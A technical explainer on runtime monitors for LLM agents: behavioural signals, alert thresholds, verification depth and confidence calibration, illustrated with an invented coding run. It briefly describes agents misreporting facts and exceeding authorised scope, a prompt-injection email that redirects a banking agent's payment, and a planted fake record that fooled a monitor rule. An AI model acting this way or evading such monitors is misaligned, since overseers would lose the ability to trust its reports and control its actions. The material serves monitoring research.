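# Runtime monitoring of LLM agents' reasoning with behavioural metrics and alert thresholds

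## What a monitor of agent reasoning reads and what counts as an alarm

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program as it runs and raises an alarm when something appears to be going wrong. It is based on runtime verification, which checks the execution that takes place instead of proving beforehand that every possible execution is safe. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that language models are well suited to this approach because their outputs vary from run to run, their makers keep updating them, and their internal reasoning is too opaque for a proof of safety before deployment.

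An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A monitor of agent reasoning computes numbers, called signals, from the agent's behaviour at each step and raises an alarm when a signal crosses a set limit, called the threshold. The usual aim is to judge during a run whether it is likely to fail, so that someone can step in before the agent wastes more resources or does damage. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) calls this agent failure prediction.

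### The agent's loop, and a run to work with

The model reads the task and the record so far, writes its reasoning, and issues a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this test". Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated record and continues until it writes a final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to the Claude models, gives a minimal example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model reasons, calls a weather tool, receives "20°C, sunny" and answers.

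A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last; many papers call it a trajectory. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes for itself before it acts or answers. The literature uses "step" in two ways, which *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) distinguishes. A trajectory step is the input and output of a single model call, while a reasoning step is a passage of the reasoning trace between two blank lines, so one trajectory step can contain dozens of reasoning steps. A monitor can compute signals for either kind of step. Here, "step" on its own means a trajectory step.

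The following example run is invented and short enough to calculate its metrics by hand. A coding agent receives a bug report with two requirements, to fix the bug and to break nothing else. At each step, it states how confident it is of success on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Step | What the agent does | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 60 |
| 2 | Opens the file | 65 |
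| 3 | Edits the code | 70 |
| 4 | Runs one test, which fails | 40 |
| 5 | Edits again | 60 |
| 6 | Reruns that test, which passes | 85 |
| 7 | Writes "looks correct" | 95 |
| 8 | Declares the task done | 95 |

The run fails because the agent broke something while fixing the bug, and another test in the suite, which it never ran, now fails. Nothing in the record from step 6 onwards shows this directly.

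### From the raw run to a response

A monitor has to capture the run, split it into steps, compute signals, compare them with a threshold, alert someone, and respond. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a small framework with nearly this sequence of parts and applies it to RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. The framework logs model calls, tool calls and results, and converts them into events that record the agent's state, the action it took and the state that followed. It then counts how often each action leads from one state to another. A model checker, a program that calculates the properties of such state models, uses these counts to compute the probability that the agent will reach a fix and the expected number of cycles it will need. A very high expected number suggests a loop. If a value crosses the user's threshold, the framework can alert a human overseer or run an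 automatic response. The paper shows that the parts work together but does not measure how many failing runs they catch, and developers still have to define the states by hand.

Comparing an estimate with a threshold also involves deciding when to alert. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) uses one component to estimate, at every turn, how likely the run is to fail and another to decide whether to alert now or wait for more evidence. An operator can then adjust the balance between accuracy and earliness without retraining the estimator.

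Monitors also differ in whether the agent has to wait for them. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) suspends each tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and either allows it or blocks it and sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company's systems instead monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment asynchronously and trigger alerts when necessary. This saves time at every step because the agent doesn't wait for approval, but an alert may come after the harm.

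A signal and a threshold therefore don't fully specify a monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other embodied systems, recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to resolve the event. The same list applies to a coding agent. For example, an alert at step 8 of the invented run is of little use if the software merges the agent's change as soon as the agent declares itself done.

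### Four levels of access

Which signals a monitor can compute depends on what its operator can see, and that depends mostly on who runs the model.

**Tool calls and timings** are available to nearly anyone who deploys an agent, since the operator's own software usually executes the calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses monitors that read messages, tool calls and tool results but not the model's reasoning. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) puts the gap between an agent's actions at seconds in a fast tool loop, tens of seconds when it runs heavy test suites, and minutes when a human must approve each action. A risk score with a half-life set in seconds will therefore behave quite differently in two deployments of the same agent that run at different speeds. A signal that counts steps avoids this problem.

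**Reasoning text** comes either raw or as a summary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters its maker has published, can read the raw trace word for word. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw trace of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, and adds that its hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Customers of those hosted models get a summary only if they request one. Anthropic also returns only a summary, which a different model writes, and its recent models return an empty field by default. *A False Average* (2026) found that 35 of 55 reasoning models on OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers, returned the raw trace. It counted Claude among the 35, but Anthropic's guide says Claude returns only a summary, so the true figure is probably a little lower. The rest of the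 35 are open-weight models.

A monitor that counts hedges or self-corrections in a hosted model's reasoning may therefore be counting them in another model's paraphrase of it. The length of the original reasoning can still be measured to some extent, because OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, although it withholds the tokens themselves. Even the raw text may not reflect what the model computes.

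**Token log-probabilities** form the third level. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token it then writes. A probability of 0.9 gives a log-probability of about −0.11, 0.5 gives about −0.69, and 1 gives 0. Logarithms are convenient because adding them gives the log-probability of a whole sequence. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have log-probabilities that sum to about −0.90, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.41 for the three together.

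Operators of open-weight models can compute log-probabilities for every token, but closed models often don't provide them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while the other closed endpoints it tried either rejected the request or answered without them. OpenAI instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings from any GPT-6 request that uses reasoning. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, so a monitor of an agent built on that model cannot use log-probabilities.

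**Internal activations and attention** are visible only to whoever runs the model, either the provider or the operator of an open-weight model. Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute as it processes each token. Attention weights, which are part of that computation, set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Researchers usually turn activations into a signal by training a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes two probes that read the activations just before the agent acts. One estimates whether the agent needs a tool at all, and the other estimates how risky the next tool call will be. Software then maps the two estimates to "allow", "review" or "block". Ferrando writes that observers of a language model can see only outputs and limited signals such as probabilities. That is the position of a hosted model's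 customers, and for many current models they can't see the probabilities either.

### Rules and graded measures

Some monitors need no threshold because they check a rule that the agent has either broken or not at any point in a run. "Never pay an unverified recipient" is such a rule over tool calls. *Agents as Software* (2026) has a similar example from retail, in which the monitor blocks a refund because the agent has not yet verified the return receipt, even if the refund request itself is well formed.

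Kekatos and colleagues wrote the payment rule in a formal logic and replayed it over recorded runs of a banking agent. They describe two runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In the other, an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. A monitor that checks only the last call cannot tell the runs apart, but a rule that flags any payee absent from the earlier account data can.

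A clear-cut rule still raises false alarms, because people do pay new suppliers. On runs with GPT-4o, a crude rule that flagged every transfer fired on 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs, while the payee rule fired on 70.0% and 24.0%. The 24.0% is a rough estimate because it represents six of only 25 harmless banking runs. Someone who knows the payee rule can also evade it. A single planted line that looked like an account record reversed the verdict on 94% of the runs it had flagged, until Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to trust only the answers to lookups the agent itself had made.

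A graded measure, such as stated confidence in the invented run, takes many values, and someone has to decide which of them should raise an alarm, usually on the basis of past runs with known outcomes. If the alarm is set for any value below 50, the monitor fires at step 4, when confidence drops to 40, but if the limit is 35, it never fires. A rule such as "run the whole test suite before declaring the task done" requires no such decision, and the agent breaks it at step 8. Some monitors have features of both, such as a detector in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) that fires when an agent stays in the same state for five consecutive steps. This reads like a rule, but the five is a threshold.

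### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor watches 100 runs, of which 20 fail. It raises an alarm on 12 of the failures and on 8 of the 80 successes. Three ratios describe the result:

- Recall is the share of failed runs on which the monitor raises an alarm: 12 of 20, or 60%. Some papers call it power.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs on which it raises an alarm: 8 of 80, or 10%.
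- Precision is the share of alarms that concern runs that really fail: 12 of 20, or 60%.

Recall and precision are equal here only because the monitor raises as many alarms as there are failures. Precision also depends on how common failures are. If 20 of 1,000 runs failed, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and precision would fall to about 11%.

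Conversely, a high failure rate can make a monitor look better than it is, so an operator learns very little from precision without also knowing the failure rate. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports results for two settings of a threshold on how much a coding agent goes in circles. At the strict setting, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At the looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%. The paper also gives a precision of 85.9% and a "lift" of 1.02 for its full monitor on the same agent. If lift has its usual meaning, precision divided by the share of runs that fail, then about 84% of the runs failed, and an alarm on every run would have been right 84% of the time. Assuming the same mix of runs, the looser setting would raise an alarm on roughly 70% of the successful ones.

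Lead time is the number of steps between a correct alarm and the end of the run. It measures how early the alarm comes, which none of these ratios do. An alarm counts as correct if the run fails, even if something other than the cause of the failure triggered it. In the invented run, the confidence alarm at step 4 is correct and has a lead time of four steps, although it was triggered by a failing test that the agent later repaired, and a different fault caused the run to fail.

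Measured lead times are often short. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to 1,931 successful attacks and measured lead time back from the final harmful tool call rather than the end of the run. In 52.4% of the attacks, a rule fired before that call, by a median of one tool call. In 17.7%, a rule fired only at the call itself, and in the rest no rule fired. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains its monitor to predict failure within a chosen number of steps. Increasing that number consistently gave earlier alarms but did not consistently catch more failures.

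Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate all change with the threshold. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example with 100 runs has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a failed and a successful run. If the only score is "alarm" or "no alarm", the failed run scores higher in the 12 × 72 = 864 pairs where it raised an alarm and the successful run didn't. Another 672 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75.

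When runs are paired at random, the failed run may come from a hard task and the successful one from an easy task. A score that only tracks difficulty will then rank them correctly without measuring how either run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* examines how much reported performance comes from this effect. One remedy is to compare only runs in the same situation, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) does in an experiment on calls in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b may leak a secret. On 1,995 calls, a probe on the activations behind the model's reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.93. Two language models that read the same reasoning as text, with the secret masked, reached 0.60 and 0.36. Unlike the language models, the probe was fitted to this kind of leak, which gave it an advantage, but the gap is wide enough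 to suggest that the level of access can matter more than the choice of threshold.

The usefulness of an uncertainty signal also depends on when in a run it is read. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured how well several such signals separated failures from successes during long research tasks. Halfway through a run, none had a mean AUROC above 0.60, but they performed much better near the end. The paper attributes this partly to agents often abandoning a line of search, so doubt at an early step may concern a path that has no bearing on the final answer.

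## Measuring how thoroughly an agent checks its work

One more command to run the rest of the test suite would have exposed the fault in the invented run. A monitor can look for omissions like this by measuring verification depth, meaning how much of its own work an agent checks and against what evidence. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for it, and the choice matters because some of the obvious counts are higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

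### Four candidate measures

In the invented run, the agent checks its work at steps 4 and 6, when it runs a test and gets a result. Step 7, where it writes "looks correct", does not count as a check because it produces no new evidence.

| Measure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 2 | Steps 4 and 6 |
| Share of steps that are checks | 25% | 2 of 8 steps |
| Checks after the last change | 1 | Step 6 (the last edit is at step 5) |
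| Share of requirements covered by a check | 50% | The test covers the bug fix; no check covers "break nothing else" |

The number and share of checks measure how much effort an agent puts into checking. Counting only the checks after the last change is stricter, because any edit can invalidate an earlier result. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a demanding version of this measure in a benchmark where agents repair software that they can also operate on screen. Before submitting, the agent must exercise the relevant behaviour in a running copy of the edited software and see the result.

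A monitor can count the checks since the most recent edit, resetting the count at each new edit, because it cannot identify the last edit until the run ends. In the invented run, this count is 0 at step 3, 1 at step 4, 0 again at step 5, and 1 from step 6 onwards. The count matters most when the agent declares itself done, so an alert based on it has a lead time of zero.

Measuring coverage requires a list of requirements and a judgement about which check tests which requirement. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to make this judgement for coding agents. The models labelled whether an agent's checks tested all the acceptance criteria, some of them, only implementation details, or no behaviour. The invented run would be labelled "some". A human reviewer who labelled 180 cases without seeing the models' answers agreed with them on 89.4%.

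### Detecting a check

A monitor can look for checks in what the agent writes or in what it does.

**Phrase matching** searches the reasoning text for wording such as "let me double-check". The list of phrases can be very short. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses only "Wait" and "But" for English. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits reasoning into passages at such phrases because "Wait" often introduces a redundant check. It also reports that some of the model's attention patterns separate redundant passages from essential ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 instead of a fixed list, and GPT-5 marked a passage as reflective only if the model being studied explicitly referred to its own reasoning ("I should check"). This catches wording that no list contains, but it still measures how the model being studied writes about checking.

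**Action classification** sorts an agent's tool calls by whether each one obtains outside evidence about the work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with fixed rules in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Their program finds Python files that the agent wrote and named as tests, then counts the commands that run them. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a more general tool, TraceProbe, which converts the raw records of coding agents into a common set of actions and uses fixed rules to label each action's effect.

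On the invented run, a phrase matcher with "looks correct" on its list would wrongly count step 7 as a check, and it would miss steps 4 and 6 if the agent ran its tests without comment. An action classifier would get all three right. It also needs only the tool calls, while a phrase matcher needs the reasoning text.

Fixed rules still miss checks they don't describe. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on only 12 of 500 tasks, but their count leaves out running the project's existing tests and trying out a line of code directly. The monitor should also take a check's result from the tool's output, not from the agent's account of it. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 labels the models delivered were correct, yet 16 of the responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope.

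### Decision rules for terminal agents

The most explicit rules for what counts as a check come from Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. They studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line, and wrote a procedure for the language models that labelled the runs:

1. Find the earliest complete solution, meaning the first attempt at the whole task that the agent could submit for grading. It may be wrong. A plan or an unfinished draft doesn't count, and the agent's own announcement that it has finished is only a clue.
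2. Identify the exact tool call that completed this solution.
3. Decide whether the agent then actively obtained external evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Running a test, compiling the program, querying a service and opening an output file to inspect it all count, however narrow the check. Commands that explore the task, debugging before the solution exists, and unsupported statements such as "looks correct" do not.
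4. Take only the first round of checks, which ends when the agent changes the solution in response to them.
5. Classify the result. Any clear negative evidence means that the checks exposed an error, even if other checks passed or the agent overlooked the evidence. Otherwise, any clear positive evidence counts as a pass. If the checks crashed or timed out, there is no usable result.

In the invented run, these rules place the first complete solution at step 3. The check at step 4 exposes an error and the edit at step 5 ends the round, so the run counts as a detected error that the agent failed to repair. The passing test at step 6, which misled the agent, comes after the round and isn't counted. The study therefore measures how well agents judge their first solution. To judge the final one, a monitor would need to reapply the rules after every edit.

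### How often the checks were right

Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and obtained 2,669 usable records. Three language models labelled each record, and the researchers used the majority label. To check whether a first solution was correct, they replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to the tool call that completed it, then ran the benchmark's official grader. This worked for 98% of the solutions they tried to replay. The labels are less reliable, since the best of the three labelling models reached 86.67% accuracy on only 20 records that people had reviewed.

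The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases. An alert for "no check at all" would thus almost never have fired, although the agents' first solutions were wrong about two times in three. Averaged over the ten models and scaled to 100 first solutions, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Checks exposed an error | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 68 wrong solutions | 42 | 26 |
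| 32 correct solutions | 3 | 29 |

As a detector of wrong solutions, the agent's own check has a recall of about 61% and a precision of about 93%. A failed check is strong evidence that the solution is wrong, but a passed check raises the probability that it is correct from 32% to only about 52%.

Better models did not catch a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75%. GPT-5.5 got its first solution right about four times as often, so its errors were probably harder to spot. But it fixed 75.46% of the errors it detected, compared with 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B.

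All ten models ran in the same scaffold, the software around the model. Its basic instructions do not call for any verification, so the near-universal checking seems to come from the models. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold could change how agents check and how often.

### What improved the results

Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller models to check and repair their work better. Each smaller model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over to test and fix it. They kept only the runs that ended in success and trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part. Success on TerminalBench2.1 rose from 26.59% to 36.33% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 46.44% to 63.30% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 38.20% to 49.81% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, reaching 27.72%, 55.06% and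 45.32% respectively, probably because those runs show how to check the stronger model's solutions rather than the smaller model's own.

During these demonstrations, the stronger model had instructions defining sufficient evidence. A check had to come after the last relevant modification, examine the real final product, run to completion, and leave that product unchanged. It also couldn't take its expected answer from the code under test. The instructions did not require a set number of checks. On tasks that all versions of a model could solve, the trained models made between 1.5% and 17.1% fewer tool calls than before training. They wrote several times more text, but a monitor that counts actions would have recorded slightly less activity from the better agents.

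### Whether more checking goes with correct results

A higher count of checks does not indicate a higher chance of success. Chen and colleagues examined 3,000 runs by six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files on 97.6% of the issues and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and solved 71.8%. When agents wrote new test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. Differences in difficulty probably explain this gap, since a struggling agent has more reason to test again.

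The result of the agent's last test is also a weak signal. In FeatureArc, ten agents extend a software feature in successive stages, and hidden tests grade each stage without the agent seeing the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that 52.7% of stages in which the agent's own last test passed also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages in which it failed. An alarm on every failing last test would be nearly useless, since by these figures it would have flagged about 15% of the failed stages and 13% of the successful ones. This conflicts with the 93% precision in the terminal study, but Luo and colleagues looked at the first round of checks, before any repair, rather than the last test. When a test still fails at the end, the agent has often decided to ignore it. In FeatureArc, agents dismissed 321 of 367 such failures as unrelated or already present,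 and in only 23 of those cases had they checked by running the same test on the original code.

Coverage predicts success somewhat better. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion, and 42.1% of the time when they exercised only some. The gap is still about 12 points when comparing agents on the same stage of the same task, so difficulty doesn't explain it. An alarm on every stage without full coverage would have caught about 38% of the failed stages and flagged about a quarter of the successful ones. Many of the failures it would have missed come from checks that test the right behaviour against the wrong expected answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages that passed fully covering checks but failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the first expectation that the code failed to meet was written explicitly in the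 specification.

The largest differences appear for checks after the last edit. Wang, Liang and colleagues reviewed 116 runs in which agents with screen access had changed the code, and estimated success rates with and without a final look at the running application:

| Type of task | Checked after the last edit | Did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | 83.7% | 10.6% |
| DevOps (running and configuring services) | 68.1% | 5.9% |
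| Web | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Games | 16.6% | 12.8% |

The samples are small, with only 7 to 24 checked runs per type, and the researchers present the figures as associations. An agent that never gets its repair to work may also run out of time for a final check, so the missing check may result from the failure rather than cause it. A monitor could still use the missing check as a signal, since it only needs one that goes with failure. A standard that flagged every gap in coverage would be too strict, because reviewers in the same review found some gap in what the agent had checked in 82 of 84 failed runs and 36 of 41 successful ones.

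Checks made only in the reasoning text change very little. Long and colleagues studied four open-weight models on mathematics problems and found that between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The models also reflected most on MATH500, the easier benchmark, so the amount of reflection is a poor guide to whether a problem needs it. Suppressing the kinds of recheck that had rarely found errors before cut token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy. Similarly, in *First Try Matters* (2025), reasoning after the first candidate answer took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4% to 3.5% to accuracy. In the terminal study, by contrast, average accuracy rose from 31.93% for the first complete solution to 57.34% at the end of the run. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap fits the view that a check helps mainly when it gives the model new evidence.

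### Setting lower and upper limits

An alert for too little checking needs a lower limit. The evidence favours setting this limit on coverage and on checks since the last edit, and applying it when the agent declares itself done. For the invented task, the limit could be one check per requirement since the last edit. The agent has made one check for two requirements, so the alert fires at step 8. An alert that required only one check in total would not fire.

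An upper limit can also make sense, because failing agents often check more. An agent that reruns the same test without editing anything may be stuck in a loop, though other signals can detect this more directly. However, the normal number of actions varies greatly between types of task. In CUA-SWE, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 6 screen actions in successful Web runs and 17.5 in failed ones. On mobile apps, the medians were 36 for successful runs and 46 for failed ones. An upper limit of 16 actions would flag at least half of the failed Web runs and about a quarter of the successful ones, but also more than three quarters of the successful mobile runs. The actions include exploration as well as checks, and the benchmark counts them differently for each type of task. For these reasons, it is better to set each limit from past runs of the same type.

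The relationship between screen actions and success can reverse between task types. Claude Opus 5 took fewer screen actions in its successful Web runs than in its failed ones (medians of 9.5 and 36.5), but more in its successful game runs (medians of 17 and 10), although it succeeded in only six game runs. An upper limit set on Web tasks would tend to flag successful game runs more often than failed ones.

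Instructions to the agent also affect these counts. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing physical scenes in code, compares two widely used coding scaffolds. The recorded instructions in OpenAI's Codex tell the agent to "proactively run tests", but the paper found no equally broad instruction in the recorded versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. An alert threshold based on runs from one scaffold may therefore not suit the other, even with the same model.

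An operator can therefore raise the count by asking for more checks, without the agent finding more errors. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file per issue. It began doing so on 93.2% of the issues, but it solved 359 of 500 both before and after, with 27 issues going from unsolved to solved and 27 going the other way. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. Neither drop was statistically significant, but there could still be a real loss of several percentage points.

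The same thing can happen in the invented run. Suppose the agent is told to check more, and after step 6 it reruns the passing test five times. The number of checks rises from 2 to 7, their share of all steps from 25% to 54%, and the checks since the last edit from 1 to 6. Coverage stays at 1 of 2 requirements, and the fault remains hidden. If the agent instead runs the full test suite once at step 7, where it had written "looks correct", the number of checks rises only to 3, but coverage reaches 2 of 2 and the broken test shows up.

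## Measuring an agent's confidence

A confidence signal estimates how likely a run is to succeed, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the estimate falls too low. The monitor can ask the agent for a number, compute one from token log-probabilities, or apply a classifier to the model's activations. In the invented run, the agent reported a confidence of 95 when it wrote "looks correct", although it had checked only one of its two requirements.

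### Three sources of a confidence signal

The simplest signal is a number the agent states at each step, usually from 0 to 100. If the stated confidence is c, the uncertainty is 100 − c. This works with any model, and it adds only a few tokens per step if the agent writes the number as part of its tool call. A separate model call at each step uses more tokens because the model has to reread the record of the run.

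The wording of the question affects what a confidence score measures. In its main prompt, *Last Step Matters* asked how likely the next action was to retrieve useful information. An agent can be rightly sure that a web page will be useful and still have little chance of solving the task. The paper also used two alternative prompts about how likely the current path was to lead to the correct final answer, which is closer to what a monitor needs.

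A monitor can estimate an agent's confidence from log-probabilities without asking the agent a question. The table shows the usual statistics for the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Statistic | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Sum of the log-probabilities ÷ number of tokens | −0.30 |
| Minimum log-probability | Lowest value among the tokens | −0.69 |
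| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | 1.35 |

Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model could have written but didn't. At one position it is −Σ p log p over all candidate tokens, where p is a token's probability. Two candidates with probability 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. A monitor usually averages the entropy over a step or takes the highest value.

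These statistics take almost no extra computation if the operator can see the log-probabilities, since the model already computes them. However, they measure the model's confidence in its next token, not in the outcome. The model may split probability between two equally good wordings, or assign high probability to every token of a wrong command.

The third source is a probe on the model's activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, take the final-layer activations at the end of each action, average them over the run, and compress the average into a vector u of 64 numbers. The confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·u + b))), where the weights w and the constant b come from past runs with known outcomes. A final step rescales the result to match observed success rates. They estimate that the computation takes under 0.05 milliseconds on a standard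 graphics processor. It is harder to get access to the activations and enough labelled runs to train the probe.

Researchers also run the same task several times and measure how much the answers agree. This method requires completed runs, so it can't score a run that is still in progress.

### Calibration

A confidence signal is calibrated if its numbers match observed success rates, so that about 80% of runs with a confidence of 80% succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. To compute it, researchers sort runs into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and average the gaps between confidence and success rate:

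ECE = Σ (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on five runs, three of which succeed, and 50% on five others, two of which succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.30 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The table compares this agent with two alternatives on the same ten runs. It includes the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

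| Confidence on the two groups of runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A constant 50% is perfectly calibrated here because half the runs succeed, but no threshold on it can separate the runs. In one setting that Mammen and colleagues tested, a calibrated log-probability score likewise had an ECE of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling 90% and 50% to 60% and 40% removes the calibration error without changing the order of the runs, so the AUROC stays the same. An operator who chooses a threshold from past runs therefore mainly needs a good ranking. Calibration matters when someone takes the number literally, for example by asking for an alert "below 50%".

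Agents tend to be overconfident. Halfway through the research tasks in *Last Step Matters*, their mean stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.46 to 0.34. Part of the gap between confidence and success may be due to the prompt, which had agents rate the usefulness of a step rather than the chance of success.

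### A low-confidence alert on the invented run

In the invented run, an alert for stated confidence below 50 fires at step 4, just after the agent does the most useful thing in the run, finding a fault. Stopping the agent there would interrupt a repair that was about to work. At step 8, the agent wrongly declares the task done with a stated confidence of 95, so the alert does not fire.

Other summaries of the same numbers don't help. Mean confidence is 71 over the whole run and 92 over the last three steps. Confidence at the last step is 36 points above its average over the first five. In the research tasks, confidence at the end was 15 points above its earlier average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones, so a monitor based on this rise would rate the invented run as more likely to succeed.

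Stated confidence dropped at step 4 but not at step 8 because it follows the evidence the agent has seen, and this agent never saw the test that now fails.

### Combining signals from a whole run

A single number per step leaves out how confidence develops. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turn the log-probabilities of a run into 48 features and fit a logistic regression that predicts success from them. They call the method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). The features belong to four families:

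- 19 describe dynamics, such as the change in average token confidence from one step to the next, and the mean, spread and extremes of these changes.
- 14 describe position, meaning the values at the first and last steps.
- 10 describe stability within steps, such as the standard deviation of token confidence divided by its mean.
- 5 describe structure, such as the number of steps and the number of tokens per step.

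Applying the dynamics calculation to stated confidence in the invented run gives changes of +5, +5, −30, +20, +25, +10 and 0, with a mean change of 5 and a largest drop of 30. Some of the 48 features have "attention" in their names, but HTC computes them from token probabilities, not attention weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks of factual questions, reasoning problems and assistant tasks, with 165 to 500 runs per benchmark. A language model judged whether each answer was correct and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. For three of the benchmarks, the table compares the agent's stated confidence with a reduced version of HTC that keeps only the most useful features.

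| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

HTC improved calibration far more than ranking, especially on Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, it mostly corrected the agent's overall overconfidence and only slightly improved how well the confidence scores separated good runs from bad ones.

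The pooled results look stronger. On 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 features reached an AUROC of 0.843, and the five structure features alone reached 0.783. The 0.843 is higher than the reduced version's AUROC on any single benchmark, which ranged from 0.644 to 0.816. Mixing easy and hard benchmarks probably explains much of the difference, since the length of a run can indicate which benchmark it comes from.

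A trained HTC model doesn't always carry over to new tasks. A model trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained on HotpotQA. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC was 0.645, the same as with direct training, but the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. An alarm threshold copied from the first benchmark to the second would therefore have been badly wrong, even though the ranking was no worse.

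HTC scores a run in less than a millisecond, but its main results are for completed runs. The single most important feature most often came from the first or last step, and last-step features aren't available to a monitor until the run ends.

### When confidence becomes informative

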